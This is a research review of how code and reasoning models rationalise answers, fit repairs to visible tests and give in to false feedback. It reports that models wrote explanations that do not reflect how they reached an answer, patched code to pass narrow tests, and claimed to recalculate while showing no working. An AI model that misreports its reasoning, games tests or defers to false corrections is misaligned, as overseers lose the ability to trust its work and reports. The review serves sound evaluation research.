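Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer shapes the reasoning that a model writes for it. They took questions from a public chatbot-comparison site, paired them with answers by a strong model, and had the much smaller Qwen3-4B write reasoning leading from each question to its answer. They then measured three kinds of anchoring, or dependence on the answer:

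- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about its own next word. At each point measured, it is *H*(next word | question, reasoning so far) − *H*(next word | question, answer, reasoning so far), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
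- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict for somebody who has read the reasoning.

The table compares four ways of asking for the reasoning. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is roughly the level of reasoning written without the answer. The last column gives the share of explanations in what Peng and colleagues call the "Reason" zone, where trajectory and probabilistic anchoring are both low.

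| Request to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | "Reason" zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| The same, in stronger words | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write an abstract plan first, then the reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased the answer's influence on what the model wrote next. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who keeps thinking of a white bear because they were told not to. Having the model write a plan first worked better. It lowered all three measures, even though the model could still see the answer while it wrote both the plan and the reasoning. The plan lists the kinds of step to take, such as retrieving a fact or drawing an inference, and describes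 each without its result, as in "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5".

The benefit of planning looks reliable, but the white-bear effect does not. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, the plan again lowered all three scores. The instruction to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8 and slightly increased the share in the "Reason" zone. An earlier version of the paper supported the white-bear claim with a different measure, which they dropped after a recalibration left almost no difference between hiding the answer and the plain request.

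The "Reason" percentages also depend on which methods were compared. The border of the zone lies at a score of 50, which the researchers set as the median score of the four methods in the table. With a different set of methods, the same explanations could fall on the other side of the border. The percentages can be used to rank the methods, but they don't show that 62% of the ordinary explanations were rationalisations.

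The researchers then trained other models on such reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on ordinary reasoning written with the answer visible, and to 44.2% with the best version of the planning method. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a habit of reasoning towards a known answer. They also note that the training data had little mathematics at that level, so reasoning written without the answer might have lowered the score too. They did make that comparison on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, and seeing the answer did little harm there. Training on reasoning that a strong model wrote without seeing the answer scored 45.2, and training on reasoning written with the answer visible scored 44.0. The method of using the answer mattered more, as the planning method scored 48.2.

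Not all of these measures would suit output prediction. A perfect trace of a program makes its output completely predictable, so a high probabilistic score would indicate success. Lexical anchoring has the same problem, because a sound trace has to arrive at the output. Trajectory anchoring is more promising. A model that can follow a program should be nearly certain of each step without seeing the output, so a large drop in its uncertainty when it is shown the output would suggest that it needed the output to write the trace.

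### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Models can also rationalise answers they have not been shown, for example when they answer before explaining, as several did in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiment. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read explanations by four models in logic, factual questions, mathematics and biology. They judged that 185 of the 790 explanations for correct answers (23%) did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. Of all the explanations they judged unfaithful in this sense, about 42% looked like justifications of a predetermined answer. The experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps.

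In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers. They recorded each model's activations (its internal numerical state) just before it began to reason, and from these built a probe, a simple calculation that predicts the final answer. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On three kinds of question, about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, 14 of the 15 scores were above 0.9. On logic questions, they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning helped the models most on the logic questions, which suggests that they worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

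The researchers next pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often changed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. Some of the resulting explanations contained invented facts. For example, when explaining why a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible, one model wrote that he was a basketball player. Other explanations gave true premises and a conclusion that did not follow. However, the push continued through the final answer, so it may have partly changed the choice of the last words rather than a belief that shaped the reasoning. The method also had little success on the only tested model that was specially trained to reason.

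These results show that a coherent explanation can support an answer that the reasoning did not produce, but they don't establish that a correct answer from a verifier has the same effect. Cox and colleagues pushed the models towards wrong answers, which the models could justify only by inventing something or drawing a conclusion that didn't follow. When the feedback gives the correct output, a true explanation is available.

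There is still reason for concern about code. If a model has to trace a program to find its output, as it has to work through a logic question, it may have no settled answer when it starts to write. Feedback that shows the correct output then gives it one. The model's failed explanation also usually stays in the conversation, and Cox and colleagues found that models readily follow bad reasoning they are given. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its correct answer more than half the time.

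### Correct repairs with wrong explanations

No one appears to have published an experiment that shows code models a program's true output and then grades their revised explanations. The closest studies either give models much more than the output or focus on program repair.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), researchers gave a language model a program and a line-by-line record of its run, and asked it to describe the run in words. In the prompt, they warned that bugs could make the code do something other than its names suggest, and told the model to stick strictly to the record. A verification step followed. Explanations made this way are likely to be sound, but the model mostly has to transcribe the record, which contains every intermediate value, while the output alone gives only the last one.

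*NExT* (2024) used such records to teach a model to explain bugs. It wrote the values into the program as comments and trained Google's PaLM 2-L on explanations that led to successful repairs. The share of programs the model fixed rose by 26.1 percentage points on one Python benchmark and 14.3 on another, and the model also improved on programs without a record. The paper had people judge the explanations and also tested whether they helped smaller models make the repair. The second test measures usefulness more than truth, since an explanation could name the wrong cause and still suggest the right change.

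Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand (2024), in *CodeMind*, give an example of exactly this. They asked models to repair programs that failed a test, and included the test in the prompt, so the models could see the correct output for one input. One function was supposed to multiply the odd digits of a number. For 5576543 it should return 5 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 2625, but it returned a 23-digit number because of this line:

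```
product *= product * int_digit
```

The operator `*=` already multiplies by the current product, so the line multiplies by it twice. Gemini 1.5 Pro submitted a correct program but placed the bug somewhere else in its explanation. It also left out a 5 when tracing the odd digits, listing only 5, 7, 5 and 3. Those digits multiply to 525, which doesn't match the output in the prompt.

GPT-4's error on another program looks more like copying. The function was supposed to find how deeply a set of brackets was nested, but it subtracted 1 from the wrong variable. On the test input, it returned 3 instead of the correct 4. GPT-4 gave the result as 4 without tracing the program and blamed the way the text was split into groups, but still wrote a correct repair. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 inferred the function's purpose from its name.

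To see how common this was, the researchers inspected successful repairs by models that had failed at least one of three related reasoning tasks on the same program, such as predicting its output. A shortcut or lucky error seemed to explain 27 of the 60 repairs where the model had failed all three tasks, and 114 of the 288 where it had failed one or two. The researchers inspected only repairs they already had reason to doubt, so these are not rates for all repairs.

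The problem appears to be rare in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model they tested, with only 2 suspicious repairs among the 14 inspected. The paper's percentages imply that it repaired 156 of 157 programs and passed every reasoning task on 142 of them, so the suspicious cases were about 1% of its repairs. DeepSeek-R1 did worse, with 14 suspicious repairs out of 25, the highest proportion of any model in the group that had failed one or two tasks. Liu and colleagues still count it among the models that use reasoning about execution when they repair code.

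### Programs fitted to the visible tests

A form of rationalisation also occurs in program repair, where a model that sees a test can write code to pass it without solving the general problem. At the extreme, it could add a line that returns 2625 whenever the input is 5576543.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) documents milder forms of this. In one task, models changed their code to produce the exact error message that the tests expected. In others, models included pieces of the tests in their programs, and these sometimes conflicted with the task description. Phi-4 solved one task with or without seeing the tests, but wrote simpler and less reusable code when it could see them.

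Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often code that passes a visible test fails hidden ones, using 449 real problem reports from Python projects. For each report, a language model wrote a repair and a test. If the repair failed the test, a loop revised the repair or the test for up to 15 rounds. Before any revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs passed the visible test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. Including the repairs that passed after revision raised the rate to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

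Repairs that first failed the visible test and later passed it did much worse than these totals suggest. The table covers only these repairs. It compares loops that showed the model the test, loops that hid it but gave other clues such as the faulty line, and loops that revealed only whether the repair had passed.

| Model | Information in the loop | Came to pass the visible test | Of these, failed hidden tests |
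|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and other clues | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Other clues only | 18 | 13 (72.2%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Test and other clues | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Other clues only | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
| GPT-4o | Pass or fail only | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

Hiding the test didn't solve the problem, since more than half of the repairs failed in every condition. With so few cases, the differences between the rows could easily be chance. Showing the expected result may therefore matter less than repeatedly selecting for code that passes one narrow check. With the test visible, Claude's net gain was only 5, because one of its 8 good repairs had already been correct and the loop broke two other repairs that had worked before.

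Not all of these failures were attempts to fit the test. The models also wrote the tests, some of which were probably wrong or incomplete. In one example, the web framework Django displayed stored data in Python's format instead of standard JSON. The visible test covered one ordinary value, and the revised code converted values to JSON, which is a sensible general solution rather than code for one particular input. It failed the hidden tests because they included a value that JSON cannot represent, and the model had missed that case. For that value, the code returned the placeholder for an empty field.

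When Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the projects' real tests, the failure rate dropped to 5.8% for Claude and 11.3% for GPT-4o. Better tests probably helped, but the failure rate was also measured differently. Because the loop could now see those tests, only the projects' older tests were left to detect a bad repair, and these check that existing features still work, not that the repair handles new cases of the reported problem.

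## Telling understanding from compliance

A model can revise its explanation to satisfy a verifier without gaining a correct account of the program. The revised explanation alone can't settle which has happened, because even a sound one covers a single run on a single input. Better evidence comes from cases the feedback did not cover. For practical purposes, a model understands a program to the extent that it can work out what the program does in such cases. After a real correction, it should

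- predict the output for a new input,
- give the same output for an equivalent program that looks different, and
- keep its right answer when the verifier falsely says that it is wrong.

Feedback doesn't change the model's weights, so a correction lasts only as long as the conversation, and the follow-up questions have to be asked in that same conversation. As a control, the model should also answer them in a new conversation, without having seen the correction. If it does just as well there, it was already able to trace the program, and the feedback only corrected a slip.

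### Three tests on one program

Qwen2.5-Coder's correction on `minPossibleSum` can illustrate all three tests. Here is the function again:

```
def minPossibleSum(n, target):
    candidate = 1
    chosen = {1}
    while len(chosen) < n:
        candidate += 1
        if target - candidate not in chosen:
            chosen.add(candidate)
    return sum(chosen)
```

For the input (1, 1), the model first answered 3, as if `n` were the number of times the loop runs, and changed its answer to 1 after feedback.

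Two new inputs would show whether the model now reads the loop correctly. For (2, 1), the loop runs once. The candidate becomes 2, and since 1 − 2 = −1 is not in the set, the function adds 2 to the set and returns 1 + 2 = 3. For (2, 3), the loop runs twice. The function skips 2 because 3 − 2 = 1 is already in the set, then adds 3 and returns 1 + 3 = 4. The table shows what a model would predict if it misread the function in various ways.

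| Reading of the function | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The loop runs `n` times | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| The loop never runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The `if` line makes no difference | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| It adds the first `n` whole numbers that are not above `target` | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The original error gives the right answer for (2, 3), because the loop runs twice on that input. Only (2, 1) would expose it. A model that ignores the `if` line would get (2, 1) right and (2, 3) wrong, so the test needs both inputs.

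The last reading in the table comes from SemCoder's answer about (1, 1), which Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give as an example of sound reasoning at the first attempt. The answer's trace of the run is correct, but it opens by describing the function as a sum of the first `n` positive integers less than or equal to `target`. That description fits (1, 1) but neither of the new inputs.

Passing on both inputs rules out these four misreadings but not every possible one. A failure is also ambiguous, because an arithmetic slip looks the same as a misread loop unless somebody checks the explanation.

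Replacing `chosen` with `eAJMfVcq`, the meaningless name in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's version, gives an equivalent program, so the correct outputs are still 1, 3 and 4. The model should be asked about (2, 3) this time, because it could answer (1, 1) by copying its corrected answer from earlier in the conversation. A correct answer would show that the model's reading doesn't depend on that one name, but the model could still be relying on memory, because the function's name still identifies the LeetCode problem. A wrong answer wouldn't prove a lack of understanding, since renaming makes programs harder for people to follow too, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out.

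The false correction is that `minPossibleSum(1, 1)` returns 3. A model that has understood the loop should object that 1 < 1 is false, so the loop cannot run and nothing is added to the set. A compliant model would explain how the function returns 3, and could do so by repeating its own first explanation, which is still in the conversation.

A model that gives in to a false correction may be unable to trace the program, or it may be able to trace it correctly and still defer to the verifier. Asking about (2, 1) afterwards could help separate the two cases. If the false correction changed how the model traces the loop, it should now answer 6. If it answers 3, the correction changed only the disputed output. Standing firm is also weak evidence by itself, since a model that never changes its answer would pass without understanding anything. To show understanding, the model must also accept true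 corrections of its wrong answers.

### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested equivalent programs on a larger scale, with five semantics-preserving mutations.

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `sum` | `uoWIfiQc` |
| Mirror a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` | `0 == n % 2` |
| Swap the branches of an if-else | `if x > 0`, then A, else B | `if not (x > 0)`, then B, else A |
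| Convert a loop | `for n in nums` | `while i < len(nums)`, with a counter `i` |
| Unroll a loop | The loop does all the iterations | The loop stops one or two iterations early, and copies of its body follow it |

For each rewrite, they created up to two variants of a program, each with one change, and checked that each variant still passed the program's tests. They seem to have asked the model about each variant separately. If so, the experiment measures how consistently a model reads programs, not whether a correction carries over from one version to the next.

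The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs for which each model predicted the right output. The last column divides the score for unrolled programs by the score for the originals. (GPT-5.2's original score is 97.1% here and 97.5% elsewhere in the paper.)

| Model | Original | Converted loop | Mirrored | Renamed | Swapped | Unrolled | Unrolled ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
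| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 10.9 | 0.33 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 27.1 | 31.3 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 8.4 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 30.1 | 9.4 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 10.4 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 76.6 | 50.7 | 18.4 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 15.4 | 0.30 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 40.1 | 48.9 | 62.4 | 40.3 | 15.2 | 0.32 |
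| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 98.5 | 78.3 | 29.0 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 29.6 | 0.30 |

The results on CRUXEval look similar. Renaming raised the scores of eight models by 1 to 11 points and lowered Gemini 3's by 10.5. The other rewrites lowered every score, and unrolling lowered them by 17 to 63 points. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even nearly perfect models are highly sensitive to changes in a program's structure.

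The denominators cast doubt on that conclusion. They count "distinct programs" in the benchmark, but the paper doesn't report how many of those programs each rewrite could be applied to. A program without an else branch has no branches to swap. `isAcronym`, one of the LiveCodeBench programs, has no loop statement to unroll. Even when a program has a loop, unrolling it may change what the program returns. Suppose the loop in `minPossibleSum` stopped once the set held `n - 1` numbers, and one copy of the body followed. This rewrite would fail because an iteration doesn't always add a number. For (2, 3), the loop would not run, the copy would reject 2, and the function would return 1 instead of 4.

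GPT-5.2 got 139 of the 479 programs right after unrolling, and Gemini 3 got 142. If programs without an unrolled version counted as failures, even a perfect model could get only the programs that had one right. Both models were nearly perfect on those programs if there were only about 142 of them, but failed on about 70% if all 479 had unrolled versions. The published figures are consistent with either case and anything in between.

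The pattern across models suggests that missing unrolled variants are the main cause of the drop. All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether they started at 33% or at 100%. On CRUXEval, they kept 25% to 32%. If unrolled loops were harder to understand, some models would probably have lost much more than others, whereas missing variants would cut every score in about the same proportion. The paper doesn't settle the cause, so the drop to about 29% is not good evidence that strong models misread unrolled loops.

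If a program counts as solved when the model solves either of its two renamed variants, the model has two chances with the renamed versions and one with the original. That could explain the higher scores on renamed programs even if meaningless names don't help. Extra attempts also complicate the paper's finding that SemCoder solved a further 36.5% of programs in at least one rewritten form, because with five rewrites and up to two variants of each, it had as many as ten extra chances.

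Some of the instability looks real. GPT-5.2 solved a renamed version of 98.5% of the programs, so nearly all of them had one. Gemini 3 solved every original program but only 68.1% after renaming, so it failed on renamed versions of at least 30% of the programs that GPT-5.2 could solve. The paper gives no reason for these failures. Llama 3.2 solved 16.5% of the programs only after renaming, but its score rose by just 8.1 points, so it must have lost about 40 of the 185 programs it had solved in their original form. At most seven of those losses can come from programs without a renamed version. Chance may explain some of the others, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

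### Altered programs and remembered answers

A model can also get the right output by recognising a familiar program and recalling what it normally returns. Slightly changing what the program does can expose this. If the loop condition in `minPossibleSum` becomes `len(chosen) <= n`, the loop runs once for (1, 1) and adds 2, so the function returns 3, which was the wrong answer for the original program. A model that has learned only to answer 1 would now be wrong.

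Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on ten models. Each altered program differed from the original in one small way, such as a minus sign instead of a plus or `<=` instead of `<`. The researchers kept only alterations that ran without error and changed the output, then chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's. They counted a reversion whenever a model gave the original program's output for the altered version. They excluded programs with true-or-false outputs from this count, because any wrong answer would match the original's output.

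The experiments used three sets of Python programs. One contained common list functions, such as sorting and searching, that GPT-4o had written. Another contained list functions generated at random from a small set of operations, so no model is likely to have seen them. The third came from LeetCode contests. The table gives percentages for the two sets of list functions.

| Model | Common functions, original right | Common functions, altered right | Common functions, reversion | Random functions, original right | Random functions, altered right |
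|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 94.1 | 58.7 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder was right on 92% of the common functions, but after a one-symbol change it gave the original function's output more often than the correct one. The same kind of change made no difference on random functions, so the change itself did not make the programs harder. The model seems to have relied on knowing what a sort or a search usually returns. The last three models, which are trained to reason at length, rarely made this mistake.

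Contamination explains only part of this reversion. On LeetCode programs from before the models' training data ended, DeepSeek-Coder 33B reverted on 29.8% of the altered versions and GPT-4o on 12.2%. On programs from after that date, the rates were 16.0% and 8.6%. A model can therefore revert on a program it has never seen, probably because new solutions reuse familiar patterns.

In another experiment, the models saw both versions and chose the one they felt more confident about, without knowing that one was an altered copy. They chose the original 79% to 99% of the time with common functions, and about half the time with random functions. Even o3-mini chose the original in 97.4% of cases, although it could predict either version almost perfectly. A preference for familiar code therefore does not prove that a model can't follow unfamiliar code.

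These results add to the doubts about loop unrolling. Three models from early 2025 got between 95% and 100% of the altered LeetCode programs right, so it would be surprising if the much newer GPT-5.2 got fewer than a third right after a rewrite that left the programs' behaviour unchanged. But Yang and colleagues did not test loop unrolling. They also gave the models no feedback, so their study doesn't show whether a corrected model would notice a change in a program it had just discussed.

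### False feedback on general questions

When a model changes its answer after a challenge, a progressive flip turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regressive flip turns a right answer into a wrong one. Progressive flips as a share of initially wrong answers give the recovery rate *r* from the formula for unaided revision, and regressive flips as a share of initially right answers give the harm rate *h* from the same formula. Measuring *h* requires false feedback, because an accurate verifier never challenges a right answer.

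The distinction comes from SycEval, a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematical and medical questions. The finished models had regressive rates of 42.6%, 45.7% and 67.9% under rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to claims backed by citations. All three had even higher rates before any training in following instructions, so training on human preferences, which is usually blamed, can't be the only cause.

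The mutation and altered-program experiments used Python code, but most of this evidence on false feedback concerns general questions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, October 2026) used short questions that mostly tested factual knowledge. A challenge usually combines a claim that the model is wrong with another answer, and Tran separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then replayed the same conversations with different second messages.

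| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the model is wrong and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a false answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the model is wrong and states a false answer | 0 | 30 |

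A bare challenge turned 60% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 15% of the wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Stating a false answer turned 65% of right answers wrong, almost as high as the 70% of wrong answers corrected by stating the correct one. Adding an accusation made the false answer less persuasive, for reasons the study doesn't establish. Most of the apparent losses after the correct answer was stated were scoring errors, in which the first answer was already correct in a different form.

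Asking repeatedly corrected only three of the 81 wrong answers by the tenth turn, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer at the third turn corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In another test across four models, a sentence retrieved from documents about the question corrected 67% to 76% of such errors when it contained the answer and 2% to 12% when it didn't.

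The model readily accepted false answers, which is a problem for a feedback loop. If it would have accepted either answer, its agreement with the correct one is little evidence about its reasoning. But trivia differs from output prediction, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't work it out from the question, whereas a program contains everything needed to find its output. Arithmetic problems are closer to code in this respect, and the model accepted stated answers to them less readily. Of the grade-school maths problems it still had wrong after a second request, the model corrected 43.7% when given the correct answer and 10.3% when told "Try again". Even that test asked only for short answers, so it doesn't show what the model would do if it wrote out its working.

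### Recomputing or giving in

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), also from October, includes a task much closer to tracing code. The model had to follow a small arithmetic program that updated two counters over many rounds, then say whether one counter ended up above or below a threshold. Six of the study's eleven models did this task. Most of the study's roughly 760,000 replays were about moral judgements in short stories, which have no agreed right answer.

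Each replay contained a question, an answer already given and one line of pushback. Some lines stated the opposite answer as the user's opinion, and others challenged the answer without stating an alternative. A matched control had the same text without the pushback. The effect of the pushback was the flip rate with the line minus the flip rate without it, which excluded answer changes that would have happened anyway.

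Two Anthropic models reacted very differently to pushback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. The gap was 51.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, and 65.2 points after a mild challenge. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed numerical working. Under four of the six polite kinds of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and 85% to 94% of the replies with working ended with the correct answer. So most of Sonnet's changed answers came from redoing the calculation.

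Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When its reply showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one published exchange, it had correctly traced 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value that supported the user's side. The false correction of `minPossibleSum` is meant to detect the same behaviour, except that here the model made up a result instead of a trace.

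Sonnet's results also limit how far Tran's trivia results apply to code. A model that is able to redo the work can fix many errors after a bare challenge. This fits Sonnet 4.6's large gains from bare verdicts on programs in Yen and colleagues' study. But the arithmetic question had only two possible answers, so the model could also infer from a challenge which answer to switch to.

Susceptibility on general questions was a poor guide to behaviour on the arithmetic task. When a user stated a moral opinion, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved by 38.1 points, more than any other model in the main comparison, but it barely moved on arithmetic. Haiku moved by 13.1 points on the moral questions and by roughly 70 on arithmetic. On moral questions, the ranking of models by how much a stated opinion affected them was also almost uncorrelated with their ranking under a bare challenge (the average correlation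 was −0.01). A test of a code model should therefore try a false verdict and a false output separately, because resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other.

A written explanation can protect an answer from pushback even when the explanation is false. In a smaller experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's earlier answers with texts of their own. When the text was a complete, correct derivation, pushback made Sonnet abandon a right answer only 4 to 6 points more often than in the control. When it gave just the final value and the verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. But a derivation with an error planted in one round also protected the resulting wrong answer, reducing the effect of a challenge by 29 or 41 points, depending on the wording. Under the two wordings, Sonnet still corrected the false derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned the true one in only 6%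 and 4%. True derivations did not clearly protect right answers on new examples, so this result may depend on the conditions.

It still suggests a useful control for the false-correction test. By then, the conversation about `minPossibleSum` contains the model's corrected explanation, and the model may keep its answer just because it can reread that explanation. Repeating the test with only the answer "1" left in the conversation would show whether the model can rebuild the explanation from the program.

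### When changing an answer is reasonable

A regressive flip isn't always compliance, because a model that is unsure of its answer has good reason to give weight to someone else's. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) tested this idea with seven models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business, but none about code.

They first put each ten-option question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its answers,

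*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of attempts in which the model chose option *a*. If it always gives the same answer, *H* is 0. The model then chose from four of the options, after which the user suggested a new, wrong one and asked whether it wanted to stick or switch. The table shows how often models switched, averaged over all seven.

| Subject | Always the same answer before (*H* = 0) | Varying answers before (*H* > 0) |
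|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made a large difference to how often some models switched answers. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the economics questions it had answered consistently and on 77.2% of the others. For Olmo 3.1 32B, uncertainty made almost no difference in two of the four subjects. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern on moral questions, where the effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger when a model's answers had been divided.

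Guo and colleagues call switching from a consistent answer pure sycophancy and argue that other studies overstate sycophancy by counting all switches. The correction is often small. On the diagnosis questions, for example, it lowers the average rate only from 31.3% to 29.0%, so models still gave up many answers that they had given every time before. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can repeat the same guess 100 times.

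How far a model should move depends on how reliable the verifier is. Suppose a model considers only two outputs possible for `minPossibleSum(1, 1)`, giving 60% to 1 and 40% to 3, and the verifier names the correct output 90% of the time. If the verifier says 3, the probability of 3 rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%,

so switching is the sensible choice. If the model had put 99% on 1, the probability of 3 would rise only to about 8%, and it should keep its answer.

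Models may have good reason to trust a verifier more than an ordinary user. Guo and colleagues found that models switched answers more readily when the user seemed to be an expert, and a message that appears to come from an interpreter carries even more authority. A fair false-correction test would therefore ask the question several times beforehand, count only flips from answers the model gave consistently, and tell the model that the verifier can be wrong. It should also give the model room to trace the program again. A model can check the output of `minPossibleSum(1, 1)` by working out whether 1 is less than 1, whereas it can't check a doubtful diagnosis this way.

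## Checking the steps of an explanation

A verifier that checks each step of the explanation, unlike one that checks only answers, can continue the feedback loop after a right answer and show the model what to fix. To do this, it needs a way to tell whether a step is true. An interpreter can supply the correct values for a trace of a single run, but the verifier needs logic to check claims about every possible run.

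### Where traces go wrong

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* shows the kinds of error such a verifier would have to find. The researchers took 427 Python programs and chose 12 inputs for each: five ordinary inputs, five edge cases such as empty texts or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs that should cause an error. Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini predicted the results. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the kind of input. The researchers then read the failed traces and sorted the errors into nine types. The table adds up their counts for ordinary inputs and edge cases.

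| Type of error | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 47.9% | Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8. |
| Indexing | 127 | 9.1% | Claude thought `range(-11, 0, -1)` counts from −11 to −1, but it produces nothing. |
| Misreported output | 116 | 8.3% | Gemini correctly reached "aaayyyaba", then wrote "aaayyyaab". |
| Skipped statements | 113 | 8.1% | Gemini left out updates to a value inside a loop. |
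| Unchecked facts or logic | 99 | 7.1% | Claude treated 2,639 as prime, but it is 7 × 13 × 29. |
| Misread input | 97 | 6.9% | The model gets the length of the input wrong. |
| Control flow | 89 | 6.4% | Gemini took a false comparison to be true. |
| Built-in functions | 55 | 3.9% | Claude could not work out an MD5 hash, a scrambled code for a text. |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2.4% | Claude calculated part of a list of numbers and made up the rest. |

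The paper's summary names control flow and indexing as the most common problems after computation, but control flow ranks seventh in the paper's own counts. These models usually predicted correctly which lines would run but got a value wrong. The programs they failed on had simpler branching, on average, than the ones they got right. Roughly one failure in twelve had a sound explanation but a wrong answer, judging by the "misreported output" row.

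Computation errors should be the easiest to repair, because an interpreter can supply the correct value. To test this, the researchers took 439 of them, rewrote each miscalculated step by hand as a line of Python, and ran it. They then gave the model the result along with the correct part of its reasoning. This removed 258 of the errors, which the paper reports as 58%. The rate was similar for all four models, from 55% for o4-mini to 63% for DeepSeek-R1.

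Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing step-level feedback on output prediction. The feedback was generous, since people had already found the error and the model received both its location and the correct value. No control group retried without feedback, so some of the 258 corrections might have happened anyway. In the cases that stayed wrong, some models failed to use the value they were given, and others made a new mistake or had also misread a loop or a branch.

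### Turning an explanation into logic

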